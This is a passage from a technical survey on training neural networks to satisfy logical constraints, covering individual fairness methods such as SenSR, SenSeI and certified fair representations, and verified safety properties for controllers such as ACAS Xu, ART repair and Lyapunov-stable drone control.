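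The region can also come from a logical rule, such as "any gender, age within five years, everything else equal". *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) uses such rules. One of them counts two law students from different racial groups as similar if their ranks within their own groups differ by less than 24, so students who count as similar may have very different grades.

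### SenSR's search and weight update

Yurochkin and colleagues compare their search to a correspondence study, in which investigators send out matched applications to test for discrimination. In a well-known example, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés and assigned the names at random. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with African-American-sounding names. SenSR automates the choice of what to change, looking for the input

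$$x^*=\arg\max_{x'}\;\big[L(f_\theta(x'),y)-\lambda\, d(x,x')^2\big]$$

where $\lambda$ is a price on moving away from the original person $x$. Training proceeds as follows.

1. Draw a batch of training examples.
2. Move each input along the sensitive directions only, in whatever way raises the loss. The metric charges nothing for this.
3. Let the search continue in all directions with smaller steps, maximizing the loss minus the price of the distance.
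4. Compare the average squared distance with a budget $\epsilon$. Raise $\lambda$ if the average exceeds the budget, and lower it, though never below zero, if the average falls short.
5. Hold the inputs fixed and take a gradient step on the weights to lower the prediction loss there, using the original labels.
6. Repeat with a new batch.

Apart from the metric, the main difference from PGD training is that a penalty on distance replaces the projection. The limit applies only to the average distance that inputs move, so one person's input may move far if others hardly move.

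In the first experiment, a network learned to classify words as positive or negative from GloVe embeddings, which represent each word by 300 numbers. People's names should not affect the result, but with ordinary training, the network rated typical white names as more positive than typical African-American ones. The table gives accuracy in percent and the difference in average score between groups of names. The last column compares "Let's go get Italian food" with the same sentence about Mexican food.

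| Training method | Accuracy | Race gap | Gender gap | Cuisine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95 | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| Adversarial, with ordinary distance | 94 | 3.88 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Sensitive directions removed beforehand | 94 | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.70 |
| SenSR, directions from a list of baby names | 94 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| SenSR, directions from the test names | 93 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |

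The shape of the region matters a lot, since adversarial training with ordinary straight-line distance (second row) left more than half of the race gap. The sensitive directions can also be too narrow. With the 94 test names themselves as the directions (last row), SenSR nearly eliminated the gaps between names but left a cuisine gap almost five times as large as with the broader list. Yurochkin and colleagues call this fairness overfitting.

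### Comparing outputs instead of checking labels

SenSR requires a low prediction loss on similar people, which is a condition on labels. Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *SenSeI*, instead penalize the difference between the two outputs, much as TRADES does for robustness. With $f_\theta$ for the scores of $K$ classes, their search and training objective are

$$x^*=\arg\max_{x'}\Big[\tfrac1K\|f_\theta(x)-f_\theta(x')\|_2^2-\lambda\,d(x,x')\Big]$$

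$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L(f_\theta(x),y)+\rho\,\tfrac1K\|f_\theta(x)-f_\theta(x^*)\|_2^2\Big]$$

The weight $\rho$ sets the balance between accuracy and fairness.

One loan applicant shows the difference between the two searches. She is 40, and the rule counts applicants as similar if their ages differ by at most five years and they agree on everything else except sex. Write $m$ for sex (0 for female, 1 for male) and $a$ for the age difference from 40 in units of five years. Her region is

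$$R(x)=\{(m',a'):\; m'\in\{0,1\},\;\; -1\le a'\le 1\}$$

with all other answers unchanged. It consists of two separate line segments, one for each sex. Suppose the network gives applicants like her a score of $s=0.8m+0.2a-0.3$ and approves the loan if the probability $p=1/(1+e^{-s})$ exceeds one half. Her probability is 0.426, so the network rejects her. A 45-year-old man with the same answers has a probability of 0.668, so the network approves him, and he is a counterexample. If similar applicants' probabilities may differ by at most 0.05, DL2's loss is

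$$\max(0,\;0.6682-0.4256-0.05)\approx 0.193$$

A gradient step of size 1 on this loss changes the score to about $0.578m-0.022a-0.277$. The loss falls to 0.099, but the applicant treated most differently is now a 35-year-old man.

With SenSR's criterion, the result of the search depends on the label. If the woman's label is "approve", the highest loss in her region is at a 35-year-old woman, whose probability is 0.378, so the search never finds the man who got the loan. If her label is "reject", the search finds the 45-year-old man, and training teaches the network to reject him too. SenSR can still reduce the effect of sex over the whole dataset, since a search that starts from a man labelled "approve" will find women. But it trains the network to apply each person's label to everyone similar, even when that label records past discrimination.

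On Adult, both methods made predictions more consistent but less accurate. The table gives percentages. Balanced accuracy is the average accuracy across the two income classes. Spouse consistency is the share of people who get the same prediction whether they are listed as a husband or a wife, and the last column is the share who get the same prediction for every combination of gender and race.

| Training method | Balanced accuracy | Spouse consistency | Gender and race consistency |
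|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9 | 84.8 | 86.5 |
| Sensitive directions removed | 82.7 | 86.8 | 100.0 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5 | 80.7 | 84.1 |
| SenSR | 78.9 | 93.4 | 98.4 |
| SenSeI | 76.8 | 94.5 | 96.3 |

Adversarial debiasing is a group-fairness method that trains the classifier against a second network, which is trained to predict a person's group from the classifier's output. It more than halved a measure of the gender gap in correct predictions, but the resulting classifier treated individuals less consistently than one trained in the ordinary way. Removing the sensitive directions guarantees perfect consistency for gender and race but hardly improves it for "husband" and "wife", which also reveal a person's sex.

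In a test of toxic comment detection, Yurochkin and Sun swapped 50 identity terms, such as "gay" and "straight", and measured the share of comments whose classification stayed the same for all of them. This share rose from 62.1% with ordinary training to 72.9% with SenSR and 77.3% with SenSeI, while balanced accuracy fell from 80.7% to 79.4% and 79.1%. A simpler method that substitutes random terms reached 76.3%. The reported spread for the three fairness methods was between 4 and 5 points, so this experiment is weak evidence that searching for the worst change works better than choosing one at random. In predicting people's occupations from their biographies, the three methods reached between 97.4% and 97.7% without losing accuracy.

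These consistency figures come from testing a few altered copies of each person's data, not from an attack on the whole region or a proof. The theory behind SenSeI also concerns an average. If the average worst-case difference in output is at most $\delta$, the share of people whose worst-case difference reaches $\tau$ is at most $\delta/\tau$. An average of 0.01 therefore allows a difference of 0.1 or more for up to 10% of people.

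### Why categories defeat plain gradients

In the loan example, a gradient can guide the search over age but not from one sex to the other, because there is nothing between the two line segments. Networks usually receive a category as a list of zeros with a single 1, so the first of three categories is (1, 0, 0). An epsilon-ball around such a list does not work, as Ruoss and colleagues explain. A limit of 0.3 per entry allows (0.7, 0.3, 0), which still stands for the first category, and a limit of 0.9 allows (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), which stands for no category.

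Their remedy is a relaxation that lets each entry take any value from 0 to 1 and rescales the entries to add up to 1 after every gradient step. The search can then reach every category, but it can also stop at a mixture such as (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), which doesn't describe any possible person. Training on mixtures imposes a stricter property than the one intended. Ruoss and colleagues found that the method worked well in practice.

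Enumeration avoids mixtures by running a separate search for each combination of categories. The loan example needs only two searches over age. With two sexes, five racial categories and seven marital statuses, enumeration would need 70 searches for every training example.

A solver can handle the categories exactly by representing each categorical feature with variables that must be 0 or 1, with exactly one equal to 1. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes verifying fairness by giving the solver two copies of the network, constraining their inputs to be similar, and checking whether their outputs can differ by more than the tolerance. The result covers every permitted combination, but the computation is usually too slow to repeat at every weight update.

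Some categories also depend on each other. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a common definition in which the second person differs from the first only in the sensitive attribute. Under this definition, changing a husband's sex in Adult would produce a woman whose recorded relationship is still "husband". *Fairness Invariants* (2026) therefore changes dependent attributes along with the protected one, so that "husband" becomes "wife". Without this step, a search may report violations for impossible people and miss a violation for the real counterpart.

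### Training a representation and certifying it

Ruoss and colleagues split the network into two parts. An encoder $f_\theta$ turns each person's data into a shorter list of numbers, called a representation, and a classifier $h$ makes the decision from it. The aim is for one organization to train the encoder once, so that others can build fair classifiers on it without knowing the fairness rule. With $\varphi(x,x')$ for "$x$ and $x'$ are similar", the encoder must satisfy

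$$\varphi(x,x')\;\rightarrow\;\|f_\theta(x)-f_\theta(x')\|_\infty\le\delta$$

For each person, PGD takes 25 steps through the set of similar people to find one whose representation is far from that of the original person. The weight update then lowers the DL2 loss at the similar person it found, together with an ordinary prediction loss.

DL2 translates an implication into a product of two loss factors, here one for "the two people are not similar" and one for "their representations are close". If similar people may differ in age by at most five years, the first factor is five minus the age gap. A violation at a gap of 4.9 years would therefore count only a fiftieth as much as an equally large one at a gap of zero, although the fairness constraint covers both equally. Enforcing the similarity condition through the projection alone and keeping only the second factor in the loss removes this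 distortion.

If the encoder succeeds, everyone similar to $x$ has a representation within $\delta$ of $f_\theta(x)$. The classifier can then be trained with ordinary adversarial training on an epsilon-ball, whatever the shape of the original region. Only the encoder needs the logical loss.

Certification is split in the same way. A solver first computes the greatest distance $\epsilon$ between $f_\theta(x)$ and the representation of anyone similar to $x$. It is then run again to check whether the classifier makes the same decision throughout the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $f_\theta(x)$. If so, every person similar to $x$ provably gets the same decision as $x$. The check can fail even when all similar people get the same decision, because the ball may also contain representations that belong to no similar person.

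The table shows results for the rule that allows any change to certain categories and a change of up to 0.3 standard deviations in each numerical attribute. For Adult, this allows any change of gender and an age difference of up to about four years. The baseline is the same procedure without the fairness loss. All figures are percentages of test examples.

| Dataset and prediction | Accuracy | Certified |
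|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 83.3 → 81.3 | 47.5 → 97.6 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 65.6 → 63.7 | 30.9 → 75.6 |
| Crime (violent crime in a community) | 84.4 → 81.5 | 6.2 → 63.3 |
| German (credit risk) | 76.0 → 70.0 | 68.0 → 95.5 |
| Health (ten-year mortality) | 80.7 → 80.7 | 24.7 → 97.3 |
| Law School (passing the bar exam) | 84.4 → 84.5 | 11.6 → 28.9 |

These results are much stronger than the consistency figures for SenSR and SenSeI, since each certificate covers a whole region. The exception is German, where balanced accuracy fell from 69.2% to 49.8%, no better than chance. Always predicting the more common class would have been right 71.0% of the time. The network evidently became fair by predicting the same class for almost everyone. On the other datasets, balanced accuracy fell by less than 4 points. Ruoss and colleagues attribute the low share for Law School to the small weight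 of the fairness loss in that experiment.

Training the classifier adversarially raised the certified share by only about 7 percentage points at most when the classifier was a logistic regression. For a network with two hidden layers on the Health data, it raised the share from 34% to 70.8% and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points.

The networks were small, mostly with one hidden layer of 20 neurons, and certifying a person took between 0.02 and 1.23 seconds on average. With 200 hidden neurons and only numerical changes allowed, the exact solver certified 92.6% of people in the Adult dataset but took 31.9 seconds per person. A faster approximation certified 91.4% in 1.13 seconds per person.

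### Guarantees without a search

Ruoss and colleagues' certificates cover the people similar to each person in the test data. A stricter requirement is fairness for all possible people. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) describes an earlier study in which a verifier checked 25 existing classifiers against this requirement. The verifier disproved fairness for 19, was inconclusive on six, and proved it for none.

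Zhang and Sun try to preserve fairness during training instead of searching for violations. They start from a network that a verifier has proved fair, a step that took 2.3 to 38.1 minutes on six datasets. During training, the program randomly replaces some people's sensitive attributes, with probabilities chosen so that the effects on certain weights cancel out on average. They report that the trained networks were accurate and were fair in tests, and that the method was much faster than using a verifier during training.

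The starting networks that were proved fair probably gave everyone the same answer, which would make them trivially fair. On Adult, Compas, Health and Law School, their accuracy exactly matches the share of the more common class in Ruoss and colleagues' test sets. The fairness of the finished network therefore depends on whether training preserves it. Zhang and Sun say their method makes final verification unnecessary, but their proof treats each update as small enough for a linear approximation, and the cancellation holds only on average. It would therefore be safer to run a verifier on the finished network too. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) aims for a guarantee that does not depend on chance, by repairing networks that are already trained.

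*Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (Zhao and Ng, 2026) uses an average instead of the worst case. It penalizes the squared difference between each person's prediction and a weighted average of the predictions for similar people in the dataset. This identifies individuals who get unusual treatment and needs no inner search, but differences in opposite directions can cancel. If a person's prediction is 0.5 and two equally similar people have 0.1 and 0.9, their average is 0.5 and the penalty is zero, although both predictions differ from the person's by 0.4. Zhao and Ng acknowledge this and present their measure as a deliberate relaxation of pairwise fairness.

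### Who decides which people are similar

All these methods take the similarity metric or rule as given, and critics object that this metric or rule contains the real moral judgement. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) asks what it means to be similar and where the metric should come from. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) points out that policymakers would have to define a distance between people, which is not simple.

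An example from Dwork and colleagues shows how much depends on the way similarity is measured. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population, and a metric based on credit scores divides everyone into two distant groups. The low-score group contains 90% of the minority and an equal number of people from the majority. A lender who shows a hostile advertisement to everyone in that group satisfies individual fairness, since similar people see the same advertisement. But the advertisement drives away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority.

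Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying the metric is among the hardest parts of their approach. They propose that a regulator or civil rights organization supply a metric that is public and open to revision. They also suggest adjusting it where existing measurements reflect unequal opportunities, so that the strongest members of a disadvantaged group count as similar to the strongest members of the other group. Ruoss and colleagues' rule about students' ranks within their own groups makes this kind of adjustment.

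Another reply is to learn the metric from data. Yurochkin and colleagues find the sensitive directions in two ways. One is to fit a model that predicts the sensitive attribute from the others. The other is to take groups of examples that someone considers comparable, such as a list of names, and find the directions in which they differ most. Errors in the metric carry over to the trained network. Their bound on the gap between measured and true unfairness has a term that grows with the metric's error, and more training data does not shrink this term unless the metric improves.

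People's judgements can also supply the metric. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) learns one from answers to questions about which of two people is more similar to a third. For *Elicited Adaptation* (2026), ten annotators judged 500 pairs of defendants from each of two communities, using descriptions that left out race. The study also collected views on what differences in risk score were acceptable between similar defendants, so people's judgements informed both the precondition and the postcondition.

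*Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) proposes testing a similarity metric by showing people pairs of defendants who are very similar under the metric but have widely different risk scores, and asking whether the difference is fair. If people often find it fair, the metric probably omits a relevant feature or includes an irrelevant one.

Learning the metric makes it easier to obtain, but someone still has to choose the annotators, the questions and the attributes the annotators see. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) also warns that the right metric may not be a simple function of the attributes the network receives, and that a sample of judgements cannot guarantee fairness for every pair. A written rule is cruder than a learned metric, but a court or a rejected applicant can read and dispute it.

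## Conditional safety properties from 2020 to 2026: training controllers for situations named in advance

Fairness training builds a region around each person in the data. For a network that steers a vehicle, engineers can often describe the region directly, because each input is a physical quantity such as a distance or a speed. They name a situation in advance and require the network to avoid a particular mistake throughout it. The region is not centred on a data point and may contain no data at all, so training has to work differently.

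### The aircraft property in full

The best-known example comes from the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. It has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used a verifier to check ten properties of these networks.

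Property 2 is the rule about a distant, slow intruder described earlier. Its precondition limits three of the five inputs, and the other bounds come from the range of inputs that the network accepts:

$$\rho\in[55{,}947.691,\;\rho_{\max}],\quad \theta,\psi\in[-\pi,\pi],\quad v_{\text{own}}\in[1145,\;v_{\max}],\quad v_{\text{int}}\in[v_{\min},\;60]$$

Here $\rho$ is the distance in feet, $\theta$ and $\psi$ are the two angles in radians, and the speeds are in feet per second. The postcondition is that at least one other piece of advice has a higher (worse) score than "clear of conflict" (COC):

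$$s_{\text{COC}}<s_{\text{weak left}}\;\lor\; s_{\text{COC}}<s_{\text{weak right}}\;\lor\; s_{\text{COC}}<s_{\text{strong left}}\;\lor\; s_{\text{COC}}<s_{\text{strong right}}$$

Suppose at some input in the box, "clear of conflict" exceeds the four other scores by 0.5, 0.2, 1.0 and 0.1. DL2's loss is the product of these gaps, $0.5\times0.2\times1.0\times0.1=0.01$. Its derivative with respect to each gap is the product of the other three gaps, which gives 0.02, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.1 respectively. The smallest gap again gets the strongest gradient, ten times that of the largest gap.

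A drawback of the product is that the gradient's size depends on all four gaps. If every gap halves, the loss falls to a sixteenth of its value and the gradient to an eighth, so progress can slow as the network approaches the goal. A logic that translates "or" as a minimum would give a loss of 0.1, with a gradient of 1 for the smallest gap regardless of the others.

Katz and colleagues tested property 2 on the 36 networks for which the previous advice was something other than "clear of conflict", and found counterexamples for 35 of them. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and they report that this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable. When a verifier finds a violation, someone therefore still has to judge whether the property was right. A counterexample to another property was more serious, because it exposed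 an input at which a network's advice differed from the table it was meant to reproduce. The team expected retraining to fix this.

### Training on a region that belongs to no example

The usual objective averages the worst loss over the training examples. If the region $R$ is the same for every example, the average has no effect on the logical term:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{x'\in R}\ell_Q(f_\theta(x'))\Big]=\max_{x'\in R}\ell_Q(f_\theta(x'))$$

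With a single region, one thorough search per weight update would be enough, because running a separate search for each example in a batch amounts to restarting the same search from several places. If four searches end at losses of 0.05, 0.01, 0 and 0, their average is 0.015, although the worst violation found is 0.05. The share of examples for which the property provably holds can only be 0% or 100%, so researchers usually count networks or properties instead.

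Training data may also be missing where the property applies. In another property, Katz and colleagues let distances range up to 62,000 feet and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. Within those limits, the box for property 2 takes up about 0.02% of the input domain, so only about two of 10,000 uniformly drawn inputs would fall inside it. The prediction loss then has almost no influence on the network's behaviour in the box, and any harm the logical loss does there would barely change test accuracy. The property also permits a lot of bad advice, since it would hold even if "clear of conflict" had the second-worst score at every point.

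Keeping the precondition inside the loss creates another difficulty. An implication is true if its precondition is false or its conclusion is true, so its loss can reach zero either way. For the aircraft property, changing the weights cannot move an input out of the box, and projection keeps the search for counterexamples inside it. The problem is worse if the precondition depends on something that training can change, because training can then shrink the region instead of correcting the network's behaviour inside it.

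### Splitting the box until a proof succeeds

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019) developed ART (abstraction refinement-guided training) for properties of this kind. It trains on whole boxes of inputs instead of single points. They illustrate it with a small network that monitors objects near a car. The network takes an object's relative speed $v$ and direction $\theta$ and outputs scores for "report" and "ignore". "Report" must have the higher score whenever $v$ is between 0 and 5 and $\theta$ is between 0.5 and 2.5.

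Interval arithmetic, which passes a lower and an upper bound through each layer, shows that "report" scores at least −4.25 and "ignore" at most 7.625, so "ignore" leads by at most 11.875. This bound is far above the true maximum of 6.375 because no single input produces both extremes. Halving the box along both dimensions gives four smaller boxes, and the highest of their bounds is 9.125. Further cuts would bring the bound closer to the true maximum.

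ART uses such a bound as the loss, with "and" translated as a maximum and "or" as a minimum. In each round, it takes a gradient step on the weights to lower the bounds and the prediction loss, then splits the boxes with the largest bounds. It chooses where to cut by multiplying the width of each dimension by the gradient of the loss along it. If the loss reaches zero for every small box, training ends with a proof that the property holds throughout the region. In the car example, this took 11 rounds and 76 boxes.

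The original training data for ACAS Xu are not public, so Lin and colleagues drew 10,000 inputs at random and used the original networks' outputs as labels. The table gives percentages. Accuracy is agreement with the original network on another 5,000 inputs.

| Networks | Method | Satisfied all their properties | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 with known violations | With splitting | 100 | 96.10 |
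| | Without splitting | 94.44 | 94.45 |
| 9 already safe | With splitting | 100 | 96.25 |
| | Without splitting | 88.89 | 94.29 |

Splitting improved safety and accuracy, and increased the average training time only from 58 to 69 seconds per network. The original networks are a questionable standard of accuracy for the first group, because their answers may include the mistakes that training is supposed to remove. In tests by Katz and colleagues, 35 of those 36 networks violated property 2, though the researchers came to regard the violations as acceptable. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ART can enforce a rule over a box of inputs, but much weaker evidence that it makes aircraft safer.

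A second test used a network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. The test's 500 properties set safety margins around individual data points. The original network satisfied 328 of them and had 99.87% accuracy. After training with ART, the network provably satisfied 481, but its accuracy fell to 96.83%. With ART but no splitting, it satisfied 420 and had 86.3% accuracy.

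Lin and colleagues also trained eight of the ACAS Xu networks on individual points, using either 5,000 random inputs from the regions or all the counterexamples that a verifier returned. Both methods failed to enforce the properties in most cases and sometimes seriously reduced accuracy. Lin and colleagues concluded that counterexamples are a poor basis for training safe networks, but other researchers have since had more success with them.

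### Repair, and whether it ever finishes

Repair starts from a trained network and changes it until it satisfies a property. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, write the task as

$$\min_\theta\;J(\theta)\quad\text{such that}\quad g(f_\theta(x))\ge 0\;\text{ for all }x\in R$$

where $J$ measures how badly the network does its original task, and $g$ is non-negative exactly when the postcondition holds. With a weighted sum of losses, training can accept a small violation in return for better predictions. A constraint rules this out, but there are infinitely many constraints here, one for each input in the region. Counterexample-guided repair deals with a few of them at a time.

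1. Find weights that minimize $J$ while satisfying the constraint at every counterexample found so far.
2. Run a verifier to find the input in the region at which the new network violates the property most.
3. Stop if there is no violation. Otherwise, add the input to the list and return to step 1.

If the loop stops, its result is a minimum, possibly only a local one, of the problem with all its constraints. Whether the loop is guaranteed to stop depends on the model, the region and the verifier.

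| Model | Region or verifier | Does repair always finish? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Bounded region with flat sides | Yes |
| Linear classifier or single ReLU | Box | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded region | Unknown |
| Neural network | Unbounded region | No |
| Any model, even a linear one | Verifier that returns any counterexample | No |

The guarantees for simple models depend on the worst input being at a corner of the region. A box in five dimensions has 32 corners, so the loop soon runs out of new ones. For a neural network, the worst input can be anywhere in the box and can move whenever the weights change.

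Boetius and colleagues use a small example to show why the choice of counterexample matters. The model is $f_\theta(x)=\theta-x$, with inputs between 0 and 1. Repair minimizes $J=|\theta|$ while keeping the output nonnegative, so the best solution is $\theta=1$. Starting from $\theta=0$, a verifier that finds the worst violation returns $x=1$, and the next step completes the repair by setting $\theta=1$. A verifier that stops at the first counterexample might instead return $1/6$, then $1/4$, then $3/10$, and so on toward $1/2$. Each step raises $\theta$ just enough to fix the latest counterexample, so $\theta$ never gets past $1/2$.

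This did not cause trouble in practice. Boetius and colleagues repaired networks for ACAS Xu, MNIST and other tasks with both kinds of verifier. Finding the worst counterexample often reduced the number of rounds, but each search took longer, and repair of the ACAS Xu and MNIST networks usually finished sooner with the verifier that stopped early. On MNIST, searching with PGD first and using the verifier only when PGD found nothing was faster still. They leave unexplained why repair finishes so reliably.

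These results are more encouraging than those of Lin and colleagues, whose loss included the violations at counterexamples. Boetius and colleagues instead treated the violations as constraints, which may explain part of the difference, but nobody has compared the two methods under the same conditions.

The corner argument also led to a better repair method for linear regression models that look up positions in a database. These models have one input, so checking both ends of its range is enough, and a standard solver can find the best weights without iterating between training and checking. With an error limit of 100, this method repaired 72% of the models, compared with 58% and 30% for two counterexample-guided methods.

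### Stable controllers, whose region is part of what they learn

Some controllers have to bring a system to a target state and keep it there, for example to make a drone hover. Control theorists prove this property, called stability, with a Lyapunov function $V$, which works like a measure of energy. $V$ is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If it falls at every step, the system approaches the target.

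Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, train the controller and the Lyapunov function together. Write $x_t$ for the state of the system at step $t$ and $B$ for a box of states around the target. The property is

$$\forall x_t\in B.\;\;V(x_t)<\rho\;\rightarrow\;\big(V(x_{t+1})\le(1-\kappa)V(x_t)\;\land\;x_{t+1}\in B\big)$$

where $\rho$ is a threshold (not the distance in the aircraft property) and $\kappa$ sets how fast $V$ must fall. The states in $B$ with $V<\rho$ form the certified region of attraction. The property describes only one step, but that step always leads to another state in the region, so the same argument applies again. With $\kappa=0.1$, $V$ falls to about 0.5% of its starting value within 50 steps.

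Earlier methods required $V$ to fall throughout $B$, even at states from which the controller could not bring the system back. Yang and colleagues found that PGD could then always find counterexamples for a model quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. Training succeeded once they limited the requirement to states with $V<\rho$. However, $V$ is itself being trained, so the precondition can change along with the controller. The loss at a state is

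$$\max\big(0,\;\min(\text{violation},\;\rho-V(x_t))\big)$$

where the violation measures how far $V$ fails to fall and how far the next state lies outside $B$. Suppose $\rho=1$ and the violation is 0.3. If $V(x_t)=0.4$, the minimum is 0.3, and the gradient reduces the violation. If $V(x_t)=0.9$, the minimum is 0.1, and the gradient raises $V(x_t)$ instead. Once it reaches 1, the state is outside the region and the loss is zero, even if the controller still behaves badly there.

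Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* that, in the extreme case, $V$ could grow until the region contained almost nothing. Both teams add a loss that enlarges the region. Yang and colleagues choose states they want in the region and penalize $V$ for exceeding the threshold at those states. Shi and colleagues draw random states and apply a penalty whenever too few of them are in the region.

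Yang and colleagues use PGD to search $B$ for violations, add them to a growing list, and use the whole list for each weight update. They run a verifier only after training. Verification took 33 seconds for a pendulum, 1.1 hours for the quadrotor, and 8.9 hours for a quadrotor that has to estimate its state from a laser distance sensor. Counterexamples that took little compute to find were therefore enough to train controllers that a verifier could later prove stable. One advantage over the aircraft task is that there are no labels to fit, because the property and the size of the region fully describe the goal.

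Shi and colleagues argue that training on individual points makes networks unnecessarily hard to verify. Like ART, their method lowers an upper bound on the violation over small boxes and splits the difficult ones, but it also keeps the PGD loss. The table compares verification time and the volume of the certified region.

| System | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 33 s; 239 | 1.8 s; 505 |
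| Quadrotor, known state | 1.1 hours; 3.29 | 49 s; 54.39 |
| Quadrotor, estimated state | 8.9 hours; $6.7\times10^{-9}$ | 0.8 hours; $1.1\times10^{-6}$ |

Part of the speed comes from giving the verifier the boxes that training has already split. Without those boxes, the last system was still unverified after 12 hours. That system's certified region is 164 times as large as the earlier one but covers only about 0.1% of the box $B$. Small fractions are normal in eight dimensions, where a ball that touches every side of a cube fills only 1.6% of it.

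Later work extends this combination of attack and proof. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) enlarges the training domain as training shows where trajectories go, then removes the remaining counterexamples. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) uses PGD to vary the system's parameters as well as its state, so the controller trains for a range of conditions. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) allows for disturbances and uncertainty about the system. Its certified regions were up to 78 times as large as those from a method based on linear matrix inequalities, a standard tool of control theory.

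Yang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both name the number of dimensions as the main limit, and neither team worked with more than eight. Their proofs also assume that the equations of motion are known exactly, so they establish stability for a model of the drone, not for the physical machine.

### A general framework and a gliding drone

Flinkow and colleagues (2025) combine boxes with differentiable logics in a single training program. The user writes the precondition as a formula built from limits of the form $l_i\le x_i\le u_i$. The program turns each limit into a box that restricts one coordinate and leaves the others at their full range. It translates "and" into the intersection of two regions.

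For ACAS Xu property 2, the three limits intersect in the box given earlier. Property 6 covers intruders at an angle of at least 0.7 radians to either side, so its precondition is a union of two boxes. A rule for "$A$ or $B$" is equivalent to one rule for $A$ and another for $B$, so training could treat the two boxes as separate properties.

The objective is the weighted sum of prediction loss and worst logical loss described at the start. The GradNorm algorithm sets the weights during training. The search for the worst logical loss uses a modified version of AutoPGD, which makes the result depend less on the user's choice of attack settings.

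The printed formulas appear to contain two errors that would affect anyone reusing them. The box for property 2 lists the intruder's 60 feet per second as a lower bound, which would select fast intruders instead of slow ones. The inequality just above it correctly gives 60 as an upper bound, in agreement with Katz and colleagues. The table of logics gives DL2's "and" as a product and its "or" as a sum, the reverse of the rules that Fischer and colleagues published. Under the printed rules, "$A$ and $B$" would have zero loss whenever either part held.

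The earlier MNIST experiment also measured satisfaction on random samples and tested a fuzzy logic, whose truth values run from 0 to 1. Satisfaction on random samples rose from 85.64% to 98.08% with DL2 and to 99.15% with the fuzzy logic. Under attack, the fuzzy logic did about as well as DL2 (92.18% against 92.38%), but its prediction accuracy was only 86.27%, compared with 96.96% for DL2. Flinkow and colleagues chose whichever of the last ten epochs had the highest product of these three test scores, which may flatter the results slightly.

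Their controller steers a small gliding drone, modelled on the winged seeds of the Javan cucumber, by shifting its centre of mass. The drone should descend along the line $y=-x$. The network has six inputs (two velocities, the pitch angle and its rate of change, and two position coordinates) and one output between 0.181 and 0.193. Higher values make the drone pitch down. The table compares ordinary training with DL2, giving satisfaction in percent and root mean squared error in thousandths.

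| Situation and requirement | Error | Random inputs | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the line: output at least 0.187 | 0.36 → 0.66 | 96.88 → 100 | 34.38 → 98.44 |
| Near the line at a suitable pitch: output from 0.184 to 0.19 | 0.36 → 1.04 | 23.44 → 100 | 0 → 95.31 |
| Just above the line, fast and pitching down quickly: output at most 0.187 | 0.36 → 1.23 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 95.31 |
| Near the line: output changes by at most 0.3 times the change in input | 0.36 → 1.85 | 57.81 → 100 | 0 → 71.88 |

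For the second property, the share of test cases that survived attack rose from 0% to 95.31%, but the error also rose, from about 3% to 9% of the output's range. The attack was fairly thorough, with 50 steps and 80 restarts, but Flinkow and colleagues did not run a verifier. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/64, so the figures may come from as few as 64 test cases, in which case 95.31% would mean 61 of 64.

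The rise in error matters because a network that always outputs 0.187 would satisfy all four properties without steering the drone. The larger errors after training suggest that the logical loss may move the network partway toward this useless solution.

A box cannot represent some conditions, such as "far above the line", which should mean $y\ge 2-x$. Flinkow and colleagues get a constant limit by replacing $x$ with the horizontal position $x_0$ of a training example. For $x_0=20$, the condition becomes $y\ge-18$. As printed, the condition still allows any $x$ from 0.48 to 41.71, so the box includes a drone at $x=5$ and $y=-15$. The property requires this drone to pitch down further, even though it is already ten metres below the line.

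Narrower boxes would avoid this error. If $x$ can vary only between 19 and 21, then requiring $y\ge-17$ guarantees $y\ge2-x$ throughout the box. However, each box leaves out some states that the original rule covers, and approximating the line $y=2-x$ takes many boxes.

The third property, as stated, applies to no input in the range the paper lists. It defines "moving fast" as a forward velocity of at most −0.3 metres per second, but the listed range for that velocity is 0.97 to 3.49. Any network at all would therefore satisfy the property. Ordinary training scored 0%, so the experiment must have used some other region, and without knowing which one, it is hard to judge how much the improvement to 95.31% matters.

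## Four meanings of robustness, separated in 2021 and 2022

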